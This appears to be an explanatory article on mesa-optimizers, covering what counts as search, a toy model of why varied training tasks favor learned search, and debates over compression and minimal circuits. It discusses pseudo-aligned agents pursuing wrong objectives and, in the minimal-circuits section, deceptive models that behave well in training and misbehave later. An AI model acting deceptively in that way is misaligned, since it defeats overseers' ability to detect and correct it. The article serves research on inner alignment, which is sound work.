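# Better generalization through search as a pressure toward mesa-optimizers

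## What counts as a mesa-optimizer, and what counts as search

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine learning model that itself performs optimization. Given an input, it searches among possible outputs for one that scores well on an objective represented inside the model. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and asked when training produces such models, including unintentionally. It answers partly under the heading "Better generalization through search", where it suggests that training on varied tasks favors a model that works out a good action for each input, because ready-made responses will not cover every case. How plausible this is depends on what counts as search, and people who argue about it have sometimes meant different things by the word.

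In ordinary training, a programmer chooses a criterion, such as the points an agent wins in a game, and an optimization procedure, usually gradient descent, adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues call the procedure the base optimizer and the criterion the base objective. Most trained image classifiers turn pixels into labels and optimize nothing themselves. But a trained model may run a search of its own, which makes it a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses in that search is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores during training, not one a programmer wrote down. The prefix *mesa* is used as the opposite of *meta*, for optimization one level below the training process. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

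Biological evolution is analogous to a base optimizer, and the human brain to a mesa-optimizer. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes, but it produced human brains that plan toward their own goals, which is why some people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by its internal process rather than by what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. The person who designed it did that search earlier, by considering possible designs. An observer can still describe a system as if it pursued a goal, and the paper calls the goal inferred this way the behavioral objective. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five,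 a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. It looked as though it was trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that it relied on a large collection of heuristics and did little search, so "trying to win" described its behavior rather than how it worked. The distinction matters because a model that searches and a model that follows rules can act identically throughout training, then behave differently in a new situation.

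Mesa-optimizers matter for safety mainly because they pursue their mesa-objectives once training ends. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. Its reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In those mazes, an objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red produces exactly the same scores, so the rewards cannot distinguish the two objectives. In new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the blue door, or it may go just as skillfully to the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, it has kept its ability but uses it to pursue the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment, and they call the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem.

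In practice, trained agents can competently pursue the wrong target. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When researchers moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and concluded that the agents detected the goal through one particular color channel of the image. Changing only the random seed used in training could alter which objects an agent preferred. These results do not show mesa-optimization, because a learned rule such as "keep going up and right" would send an agent to the corner just as well as a search would.

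### Heuristics and search

A tic-tac-toe player can always avoid losing by completing a row when possible, blocking when necessary, watching for double threats, and otherwise preferring the center and corners. Each of these habits is a heuristic, a rule that maps a situation to an action or a judgment without comparing candidates. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* uses the game as an example of a task for which training doesn't need to produce a mesa-optimizer.

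A lookup table is even cruder. Tic-tac-toe has only 765 essentially different positions, counting rotations and reflections as the same position, so a table can list a move for every position where the game isn't over. A model that likewise memorizes the right output for each input separately can never be a mesa-optimizer.

A route planner instead holds a map and, for any start and destination it receives, builds possible routes and compares them until it finds a short one. If a road closes, some entries in a table of memorized routes will be wrong until somebody recomputes them, while the planner can find new routes as soon as its map is corrected.

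Rules, tables and planners may all arrive at the same good choice, and there is a way to measure how good a choice it was without regard to method. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed counting the possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and dividing by the number of all possible outcomes. The result is the chance of doing as well by picking at random. Optimization power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal:

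optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

Choosing the single best of 1,024 equally likely options takes 10 bits, because each bit halves the number of remaining options and ten halvings leave one. Choosing any of the top 256 takes only 2 bits. Hubinger and colleagues use this unit in a toy model that divides the halving between the training process and the trained model.

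The number of bits doesn't show how a process got them. A process can get 10 bits by scoring all 1,024 options and keeping the best, or by applying ten yes-or-no constraints that each rule out half of the remaining options, without ever scoring a complete option. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post written at the AI company Conjecture, describes working on constraints as one of the main ways people cope when there are too many solutions to consider directly. For instance, a chess player who spots a threat can drop every plan that fails to deal with it. Whether this counts as search depends on whose definition one uses.

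### Two meanings of the word

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, uses "search" to mean a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one. The more candidates a process evaluates, the more search-like it is.

Two days later, John Wentworth (2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search* with a definition that doesn't specify how the search works internally. General-purpose search takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The plan's consequences show whether the search succeeded, but the search need not have found the plan by checking consequences. Wentworth cares that the procedure is retargetable, meaning that a different goal yields a different plan. The two were arguing over what kind of model gradient descent favors, but much of their disagreement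 turned out to be about what "search" means.

Vendrov and Wentworth both count A* as search. A* is a standard method for finding the shortest path between two points. It extends partial routes, giving priority to those with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance to go. Vendrov calls it a central example of search because it typically evaluates millions of candidates on realistic problems. Wentworth counts it because it accepts any pair of endpoints. He adds that even A* solves smaller problems instead of going through whole routes one after another. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it considers problems such as how to reach Sacramento, and it uses a rough estimate like straight-line distance to choose which of them to pursue.

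A thermostat meets neither definition. It compares the room's temperature with the set temperature and switches the heating on or off without considering alternatives, which is why Vendrov uses it as the central counter-example. It comes a little closer to Wentworth's definition because anyone can change its target with the dial, but temperatures are a very narrow class of goals, and a thermostat doesn't return a plan.

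Gauss-Jordan elimination is harder to classify. It solves a system of linear equations by swapping, scaling and adding rows until each row gives the value of one unknown. It never tries out a candidate solution, so Vendrov found it odd to call it search, and objected that Wentworth's description would include it. Another reader complained that even lookup tables would count. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That probably excludes Gauss-Jordan, which handles only linear systems. But there are a great many linear systems. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, had the same worry about matrix inversion and thought the definition slightly too general. Nobody in the exchange specified how broad the class of goals has to be.

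The sharpest disagreement is over whether human problem solving counts as search. Wentworth describes someone planning a trip to the grocery store. Their calendar is tight, so they look for an open slot first and leave the choice of store for later, since there are a dozen nearby. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favors the end of the day. These constraints rule out nearly all possible trips before the planner has pictured any of them in full. Wentworth thinks general-purpose search in humans usually looks like this, and that the same capacity lets a person find housing for 13 people at two days' notice. Vendrov thinks human problem solvers directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities and rely on abstraction and analogy for the rest, and calls that kind of reasoning "not very search-like".

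### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge instead distinguishes optimizers by when they do the computation. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a direct optimizer computes its answer afresh for each case. The classic example is Monte Carlo tree search, common in game-playing programs, which explores possible continuations from the current position and picks the move that comes out best. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to answers in advance and only applies it at run time. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) explains the term as spreading the computation needed to solve problems across many of them.

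Chess illustrates the trade-off. A tree-search program needs only the rules and a great deal of computing time. An amortized player must first be trained on millions of games, but it can then choose moves with little computation. Its performance in unfamiliar positions depends on how well the learned mapping extends to them. Many strong systems combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, the Go program, uses learned judgments to decide where to begin its tree search and to estimate how promising a position is. According to Millidge, people also seem to combine them, running on autopilot in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and worth the effort.

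In these terms, mesa-optimization happens when amortized training produces a direct optimizer. Training fits a mapping from inputs to outputs, and for some problems the best way to implement that mapping may be to solve each case as it comes. The distinction between direct and amortized optimization doesn't settle what counts as search, because Gauss-Jordan elimination would count as direct, since it solves each system of equations from scratch, but it doesn't compare candidate solutions.

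### Which meaning the 2019 definition uses

The 2019 paper's wording is closer to Vendrov's. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an explicitly represented objective. This definition involves candidates, scores and a choice among them, but it sets no minimum number of candidates and doesn't require the system to accept new goals. A network that could only solve mazes, and did so by comparing paths, would be a mesa-optimizer without general-purpose search.

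In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) read the definition in much the same way. Demski distinguished selection, which can try out options and get feedback on each, from control, which steers a single course of events and cannot retry. The definition covers only selection, so a guided missile could track its target with a simple model of the world, compute its course from a formula, and have no goal under it. Demski doubted that this was obviously the right place to draw the line, since a powerful controller might do serious harm without ever choosing among options.

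Wentworth argued that the arguments for mesa-optimization rely on search in the sense of general problem solving, and Vendrov thought that Hubinger had something like this broader notion in mind. Hubinger's comments on AXRP fall somewhere between the broader and narrower notions. Asked whether a person who acts mostly on habit is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger answered that humans are a real example because they consider strategies and select among them, but not a central one, because comparing alternatives before every movement would take far too much effort. "Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

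The two senses call for different evidence, so a reader has to ask which one a claim uses. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, states that training on diverse tasks favors compact algorithms with "internal search processes". If those processes evaluate many candidates, a proof that networks lack the time or memory to do so would be strong evidence against the claim. If they are procedures that turn a goal into a plan, the claim could still be true despite that proof, and the relevant evidence would be a component that produces a new plan when someone changes the goal. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a mesa-optimizer as a model that may "search for a good answer by planning", which fits either sense. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, "searches forward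 from the box and backward from the target". Growing paths from both ends and choosing one of them is search in something like Vendrov's sense. To meet Wentworth's definition, the network would also have to plan for goals well beyond getting boxes onto targets.

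## Why varied tasks might reward search: the argument and its model

Training has to prepare a model for every situation it might meet, while a model that searches only has to solve the situation it is in. In a city with 10,000 intersections, a table of routes between every pair would need nearly 100 million entries, while a route planner has to find only one route per trip. A policy is the rule by which a model turns what it observes into actions, and a task instance is one particular situation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes diverse environments as ones where finding good policies takes a huge amount of computation before the task instance is known, and much less afterwards.

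The argument that variety favors search has four steps:

1. Reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimization power. If only one policy in a million is good enough, something has to supply about 20 bits to find it.
2. Training can supply those bits by tuning the model, or the trained model can supply them by searching for a good action when it runs.
3. Training has to spread its tuning over all the instances the model may face, while a search at run time goes entirely into the instance at hand.
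4. So the more the instances vary, the more a bit of search is worth compared with a bit of tuning, and the more training favors models that search.

Hubinger and colleagues didn't think this pressure was decisive for most models of 2019. Developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favored optimizing during training to produce a network of well-tuned heuristics. They expected search to be favored more in environments so diverse that most instances are new to the model.

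"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the argument with an analogy to evolution. Evolution tunes a plant's responses directly and has to spread that tuning over a very wide range of conditions, so the responses stay simple. Animals with nervous systems can work out some of their behavior as situations arise, and humans can find good policies in environments none of their ancestors saw. Despite doubts about how far the analogy holds, the paper calls it "to some extent, an existence proof".

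### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues also put the trade-off into a formula. Suppose an environment has N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, and f(x) of them buy a model that can do x bits of search in whatever instance it faces. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, which the N instances share equally. Each instance then receives

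total per instance = (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x, where f(x) ≤ P

The model assumes that training settles on the x that maximizes this total. One more bit of search adds a bit to every instance, but it uses f′(x) bits of training that would otherwise have given each instance f′(x) ÷ N bits of tuning. Adding search therefore raises the total until f′(x) = N or the available training runs out. With more instances, each added bit of search can use more training and still raise the total. If x stays fixed while N grows, the tuning term shrinks toward zero and the total approaches x.

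The paper gives no numbers, so the calculations here and below are illustrations. Let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x², so that each further bit of search uses more of P than the last. Then f′(x) is 2x, and the best x is half of N until x reaches 100, where building the search uses all of P.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
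| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search is barely worth having when there is only one instance, but with 1,000 instances, a model that searches gets ten times as much optimization per instance as one that doesn't.

The smooth rise depends on being able to add search in small amounts. That may be unrealistic. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. Suppose any amount of search takes 4,000 bits in addition to x². Search is then worth using only when N is above about 126, where the best x jumps from zero to about 63. Gradient descent might not make that jump even when search would be worth using, because it moves by small improvements and can reach a model that searches only through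 a series of gradually better models.

If variety favors mesa-optimizers, developers could try to avoid them by keeping each system's tasks narrow. Hubinger and colleagues suggest replacing a single general system with many separate AI services that together do the same work, and they think this might remain competitive. The toy model shows how the services could fall behind. Suppose there are 1,000 instances and a total training budget of 100,000 bits, and each system needs the same 4,000 bits to set up search. Ten services with 100 instances and 10,000 bits each would do best without search, giving each instance 100 bits. One system with the whole budget would put everything into search and give each instance about 310. A developer who chose the services would give up about two-thirds of the optimization power, unless something else limited how much the single system could search.

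### What the bits measure

A section of the paper also appeared as a forum post, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), where commenters questioned the model's assumptions. One was confused by the model's unit and asked how many times gradient descent halves the space it searches.

In a reply, a commenter proposed applying the usual formula for optimization power to the result of training. Loss is the error score that training is meant to reduce. If training reaches a loss of L, the outcomes at least as good are all the parameter settings with a loss of L or lower. The commenter admitted that a continuous space of parameters has no straightforward size. One could instead use the probability that a randomly drawn setting does at least as well.

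This meaning of P doesn't quite fit the toy model. Hubinger and colleagues take P to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps, but under this measure a run that stops improving gains no more bits, however long it continues. The formula also adds halvings of a space of models to halvings of a space of actions, and the paper doesn't show that the two should count equally.

N is hard to define too. One environment might always have the same broad features but completely random details. Another might have two kinds of instance, each fairly uniform but very different from the other. "Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that it is unclear which has the larger N, and suggests imagining that variety changes at only one level of detail while the rest stays constant. The model can indicate whether more variety makes mesa-optimizers more or less likely, but nobody could use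 it to predict when a particular training run will produce one.

### Whether a searcher costs the same in every environment

In the formula, the resources needed for search are f(x), which doesn't depend on N. The post's justification was that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same whatever environment it works in. A machine learning researcher replied that this "sounds blatantly false" unless "optimizer" covers only things like AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable possibility, and excludes humans.

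The objection is that practical searchers depend on knowledge of their domain. Knowledge of an environment gained during training must be built into the searcher, or it will waste effort rediscovering it. The researcher gave examples from computer science, such as finding the longest path through a network, which is hard in general but easy when the links all run one way and never form a loop. A searcher that exploits this does very well on networks without loops, but the shortcut doesn't help on others. Handling more kinds of problem instance may therefore require more built-in knowledge.

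One of the paper's authors answered that the difficulty of building a capable enough optimizer would certainly vary between environments, but probably less than the amount of optimization they need. The paper's footnote accordingly claims only that this difficulty is "relatively independent" of the environment. The researcher had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

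This disagreement matters because the argument works only if the amount of the budget a searcher uses grows clearly more slowly than the number of instances, N. If the searcher in the earlier example uses N·x² and not x², the N cancels out and the best x is 0.5 bits for every N up to 40,000, beyond which the budget is too small even for that. Variety then gives no push toward search. If the amount used grows with the square root of N, the best x is 5 bits at 100 instances and 10 bits at 400, so search still gains from variety in that range, though far less than in the original model.

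### Whether instances share a policy

Another reader thought the formula might get the effect of variety backwards. Developers often pre-train a model on broad data so that it can later learn a specific task from few examples, and this shared training is more useful when they have more tasks in mind. The reader's example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which handled many tasks with a single policy of predicting the next piece of text. The reader was not completely sure of the point, but it contradicts the assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy.

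The result changes if even a little of the tuning is shared across instances. Suppose a tenth of all tuning helps every instance in full, and the other nine-tenths is split among them as before. With P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², the best x never exceeds 5, however many instances there are. At N = 1,000, search supplies about 5 of the roughly 1,011 bits in total.

This is because tuning no longer becomes worthless as N grows. A bit of training put into tuning now gives every instance at least a tenth of a bit, so search is worth adding only while the next bit of it takes less than about ten bits of training. In the original model, that limit was N, which grew without bound. The argument therefore still holds with some sharing if search takes little training to build. If each bit of search took only five bits of training, for example, all the training would still go into search in any sufficiently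 varied environment. The formula doesn't specify the shape of f(x), and nobody in the exchange proposed a way to estimate it.

A defender can also say that N was meant to count only instances that need different policies. On that reading, GPT-2's many tasks are close to a single instance, and the model yields no prediction about them. This keeps the formula intact but narrows the claim, because training on many tasks is then not enough to favor search if one set of habits handles most of them.

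### Whether a model can afford to search

The toy model accounts for the optimization needed to build a searcher but not the computation needed to run it. According to a footnote, x must have some maximum because a trained model has limited computing power. That maximum may be low, since a model would have to examine about 10¹⁵ candidates for each decision to get 50 bits by trying them blindly.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov makes this the main objection. Deep learning adjusts a computation of fixed size. Vendrov's example is a network with at most 50 sequential steps and 100 million multiplications and additions per step, for a total of 5 billion operations. Even if checking a candidate took only one operation, the network could get only about 32 bits from blind search, and doing so would use all of its computation. Vendrov argues that any computation and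 memory spent on search could have gone into running a better policy.

Wentworth replied in the comments that listing actions and evaluating their consequences is a "wildly inefficient" way to search, and that better general methods do little of it. Gradient descent, for instance, follows the slope of the objective instead of testing points at random. A network that could rule out half of its options at each step would need 50 steps to get 50 bits, which would just fit in Vendrov's example. The toy model assumes, but does not show, that networks can learn such efficient methods for varied problems.

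Limiting search weakens the argument but doesn't overturn it. If the model can check only about a million candidates, x can't exceed 20. In the original example with 1,000 instances, the total is 29.6 bits, compared with 10 without search and 100 with unlimited search. The same limit nearly removes the single general system's advantage over the ten narrow services, reducing it from 310 against 100 to about 116 against 100. Vendrov also accepts that search may work best where a task has few regularities to exploit, as with an agent in randomized mazes, because no better policy is available for the same amount of computation.

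### Whether the search judges its options correctly

A model can also have enough compute to search and still choose badly. One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* wrote that search generalizes well only if the model can identify its options, predict their consequences, and judge how good those consequences would be. The commenter thought it extremely unclear whether a mesa-optimizer could do all of this well enough.

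Small errors at each step of a search add up. Suppose a search reaches its answer in 50 halvings, and each one independently keeps the right half 99 times in 100. The search finds the right answer about 60 percent of the time. If each halving is right 90 times in 100, the search succeeds about once in 200 attempts. Both searches count as 50 bits in the toy model.

The board-game programs that made search look attractive don't have this problem. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has the exact rules of each game, so its built-in search can compute the result of any move. The leading systems for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft had no such simulator. The same commenter pointed out that their developers didn't use AlphaZero's approach and seemed to leave most of the optimization to training.

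Heuristics also go wrong in unfamiliar situations, so search doesn't have to be perfect to be the better choice. A model may need to learn the rules of its environment only once. Mazes have different layouts, for example, but walls block the way in all of them. This suggests that variety favors search most when instances have the same rules but different solutions. A searcher will misjudge its options if the rules change too, and heuristics are enough if the solutions are alike.

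### Whether heuristics could be enough

The broadest objection in the 2019 exchange was that "just heuristics" could reach any level of performance, even on tasks where search would help. The commenter who raised it suspected that if a trained network did run something like a tree search, a larger network trained the same way would not. One of the authors saw it as a matter of degree, with heuristics doing pretty well in a diverse environment, heuristics plus some optimization doing better, and more optimization doing better still.

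Another participant offered a game in which heuristics seemingly can't help. It starts with an empty string. On each turn, a player adds A or B to the end, and the game replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled, fixed-length string computed by a standard cryptographic function. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the string is 1. Changing a single letter changes the whole hash unpredictably, so a player can't tell which letter is better from patterns in the current string and has to compute where the moves lead.

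From an empty string there are only 1,024 ways to play the game, so a network could memorize them. The participant also proposed a one-player version that begins with a random string, which is much harder to memorize and close to an ideal case for the toy model. There are astronomically many instances, and what works in one doesn't help in the next, but the hash function never changes. The search is tiny because about half of all move sequences win, so finding one takes a single bit, or two tries on average. A player who can compute the hash should nearly always win, while one who can't will win about half the time.

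The commenter defending heuristics agreed that the game was an exception and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but didn't yet know how to define them. The commenter later was no longer sure that a network would fail even at the random version, and wouldn't have been surprised if it got some accuracy without memorizing everything. That seems optimistic for a function designed to have no usable patterns. But the game doesn't show that training would produce a searcher either, since the network would first have to learn to compute SHA-256 exactly, and with a partly correct hash function it would win no more often than by guessing.

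The discussion then turned to whether machine learning research was a realistic task that needs search. The defender thought it wasn't, because humans learn reasonably well without searching, at least if search is defined strictly. A parent in the thread disagreed after watching a child play logic puzzles. The child began each new game by trial and error, backing up after mistakes, and gradually learned to recognize solutions early, sometimes at first sight. When the puzzles became harder or changed in kind, the child went back to trial and error.

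## Two related pressures: compression and modeling humans

A general method for solving mazes can be shorter to write down than the solution to a single long maze. Training tends to favor simple models, so it might favor search because search is compact, even when the tasks don't vary. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* makes this argument by treating a mesa-optimizer as a compressed policy. The model can store a method for working out what to do instead of storing what to do in every situation. It can also identify which features of its environment matter at run time, so it needs to store less of that knowledge in advance.

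Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest where the details vary widely but the overall structure stays the same. Go, chess and shogi have vast numbers of positions, yet a tree search guided by heuristics plays well from all of them. A classifier trained on random noise probably gains nothing from compression, because noise has no structure for a shorter program to use.

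### One maze and three programs

In the paper's simplest example, a model always receives the same maze and must output a path from start to finish. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn has a high description length, meaning even its shortest specification is long, but a program that can find a path through any maze is fairly short. Training that strongly favored short programs might therefore produce a model that solves all mazes, even though it had seen only one.

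A made-up example shows when this works. Suppose a maze of 100 by 100 cells has a solution of 2,000 moves. Each move goes in one of four directions, so it takes 2 bits to record. Suppose also that a path-finding program takes 2,000 bits, or 250 characters of code. It searches outward from the start and checks the four sides of every cell it reaches. The grid has 19,800 places where an inner wall could stand, which allows about 10⁵⁹⁶⁰ layouts.

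| Program | Length | Work per maze | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored route | 4,000 bits | Read out 2,000 moves | One |
| Full lookup table | Up to 10⁵⁹⁶⁰ routes | Read 19,800 wall positions, then the moves | All |
| Path-finding program | 2,000 bits | Up to 40,000 checks, then the moves | All |

The path-finder is half as long as the stored route but does about 20 times as much work. For a single maze whose solution had fewer than 1,000 moves, the stored route would be both shorter and faster. With several mazes, the path-finder can be shorter than a list of routes even when each solution is short. If each solution has 120 moves, the list becomes longer than the path-finder at the ninth maze. The example also depends on the model receiving the maze as input. A model that had to store the walls itself could need up to 19,800 bits to do so.

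### Length and running time

Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is an extreme case of a short, slow program. Vendrov thinks it is probably the shortest sorting program. It takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favor mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavor them. When running time is penalized, heuristics worked out during training have an advantage over computation left to the model at run time. Memory partly offsets this effect, because a network that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a long computation.

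Evolution puts more pressure on designs to be compact than gradient descent does. It selects DNA, which determines a brain's structure only indirectly, so the brain's design has to fit through what Hubinger and colleagues call an information funnel. Gradient descent has no such funnel because it sets each of a network's weights directly. This difference weakens the analogy between brains and neural networks, as Vendrov also points out. Vendrov adds that a funnel might appear if developers spread training over many machines with slow connections between them. One reader thought this overstated the funnel's importance, because search seems central to what humans can do and the reader couldn't picture an equally capable algorithm without it.

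### Minimal circuits

The 2019 paper includes a speculative conjecture about running time: neither the smallest nor the shallowest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A boolean circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates connected without loops. A program can run one line a thousand times, but a circuit needs new gates for each repetition, so its size reflects the amount of computation as well as the length of the instructions.

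Hubinger returned to minimal circuits in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). A deceptive model behaves well during training because this gets it selected, and misbehaves later. It has to spend time checking whether training is over, which gave some hope that a strong penalty on running time would rule it out. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had left this question open.

Hubinger argued that the time penalty might not be enough to prevent deception. For some tasks, such as "classify this image according to this training data", the fastest solution may be to train a model on the spot and run it. The smallest circuit for a combination of many such tasks would contain a fast learning procedure, but the model it finds wouldn't necessarily be fast, because the time penalty applies to the whole circuit and not separately to the model. If that model is deceptive on one of the tasks,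 the circuit produces deceptive behavior.

If Hubinger's premise is right, some minimal circuits contain a search, and the 2019 conjecture is false. But the proof assumes the premise. One reader asked why the fastest program would learn a policy when it could contain the finished policy, along with conditions for recognizing each task. Hubinger answered that stored solutions take more space with every added problem, while a learning procedure stays the same size. For instance, Hubinger thought it would be hard to beat gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The reader agreed that a table can't cover infinitely many inputs, but still expected very good heuristics to be faster than learning.

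### Whether search earns its cost

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov argues that this kind of compression matters much less in deep learning than in ordinary programming. People write short programs because their time is more valuable than the computer's. Gradient descent works within a fixed amount of computation, and a shorter program doesn't by itself improve the score. Vendrov allows that a preference for simplicity could still favor search in tasks with few regularities.

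Wentworth replied that search can be much more efficient than this suggests, because there are general methods for producing the heuristics that guide it. One is to relax the problem by ignoring most of its constraints, solving what remains, and using the answer as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which A* can use as a heuristic. This distance can be a poor guide in a winding maze, but the same method works on many other problems.

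Heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Looking for a free slot first, as in the grocery trip, helps a busy person plan a meeting or a workout too. So a model could reuse what it has learned about its environment when its goal changes.

Wentworth also argues that search often calls itself, as when A* breaks a long route into shorter ones. A compact model would store one procedure that can handle all the shorter routes instead of a separate one for each.

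In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov conceded that general methods for generating heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation it takes. The argument from recursion seemed even stronger to Vendrov, but only for recurrent networks, which can run the same component repeatedly. The transformers popular in 2022 ran each layer once per token they produced. This matters less when a transformer writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, since that is also a kind of loop.

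Vendrov still maintained that the compression argument was wrong for machine learning at the time. Training may select search that takes little compute because it gives good answers, which would not show that gradient descent is biased toward short programs.

### Small weights and short descriptions

Wentworth argues for compactness by counting parameter settings. If a policy needs fewer parameters, the rest can vary freely, so more settings implement that policy and training is more likely to find one of them. Vendrov objected that developers should then be able to shrink a language model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they seemed to manage only a factor of about two without large losses. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that having half of the directions in parameter space free would already be a lot, and that the free directions might be combinations of parameters,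 in which case developers couldn't simply delete half of the parameters.

Vendrov's own explanation was that training finds models with small weights. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Vendrov cited a case in which weight decay slowly favored a general algorithm over memorized answers. Bushnaq suspected that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly the same thing, and Vendrov said this would change the argument.

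Later proofs suggest that the answer depends on whether the network has loops. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly and store their weights with limited precision. Let K be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For large K, the smallest total weight that suffices is

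minimum total weight ≈ K ÷ log₂ K

in units of the smallest nonzero weight. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need a total of about 50,000. One half of the proof stores a program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights, and the looped network reads it and runs it. The other half describes a network by listing where its nonzero weights are.

This supports Bushnaq's suspicion for looped networks, but only for the best possible solution. Musat doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. The result also puts no limit on running time, so a short program could take too long to be useful.

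Networks without loops can be compared to circuits. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) proved that a weighted sum of parameter sizes roughly tracks circuit size in residual networks, a common design without loops. Minimizing that sum could still produce a circuit as large as the square of the smallest circuit's size. Jacot also notes that small circuits do worse than short programs when running time far exceeds description length. The path-finder above is such a program, with 2,000 bits of instructions and up to 40,000 checks. Much of Vendrov's objection therefore still applies to networks without loops.

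### What trained networks favor

The simplest policy may also be a bad one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to correct its errors on the training data. The description has a fixed length, while the corrections grow with every example. Suppose a crude rule takes 200 bits to describe and needs half a bit of corrections per example, while a search procedure takes 2,000 bits and needs no corrections. The crude rule has the shorter total below 3,600 examples.

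Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. A digit's shape determined the answer, while its color was an easy but unreliable clue. Small watermarks were also highly predictive, but a network had to memorize many arbitrary patterns to use them. The clue the networks relied on changed with the amount of data, as the theory predicted.

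A preference for simplicity can favor a rule like "keep going up and right" over an algorithm that searches for a path. More data can make the search algorithm worthwhile, but it can do the same for memorizing details.

Looped networks show more directly what happens when a model has few parameters and plenty of running time. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compared them with ordinary language models that did the same amount of computation with several times as many parameters. The looped models were worse at memorizing, but came close to the ordinary models on reasoning and sometimes beat them. *Tying the Loop* (2026) describes similar findings for Ouro, another looped design. Looping left Ouro's storage at about 2 bits per parameter but preserved or improved its ability to combine facts in several steps. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) says looping biases models toward repeatedly refining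 an answer rather than memorizing a separate computation for each layer.

Small networks can gain a lot from revising their answers repeatedly. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained a two-layer network with 5 million parameters on about 1,000 hard Sudokus. The network improved its answer over many rounds and solved 87 percent of the test puzzles. A four-layer version with twice as many parameters and fewer rounds solved about 80 percent.

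Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, trained a much smaller network, with about 32,000 parameters, on 1,000 mazes. It solved about 99 percent of unseen 30-by-30 mazes. An earlier design of the same size, which also passes information from cell to cell, solved about 6 percent when they trained it by an older method. A short procedure therefore helps only if training can find it.

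Salvatori and colleagues built the loops into their network and specified which cells were neighbors. The network may also solve mazes by spreading information between cells without comparing paths. These experiments are good evidence that networks can be shorter if they run for longer, but weaker evidence that ordinary training produces mesa-optimizers.

### Predicting people who plan

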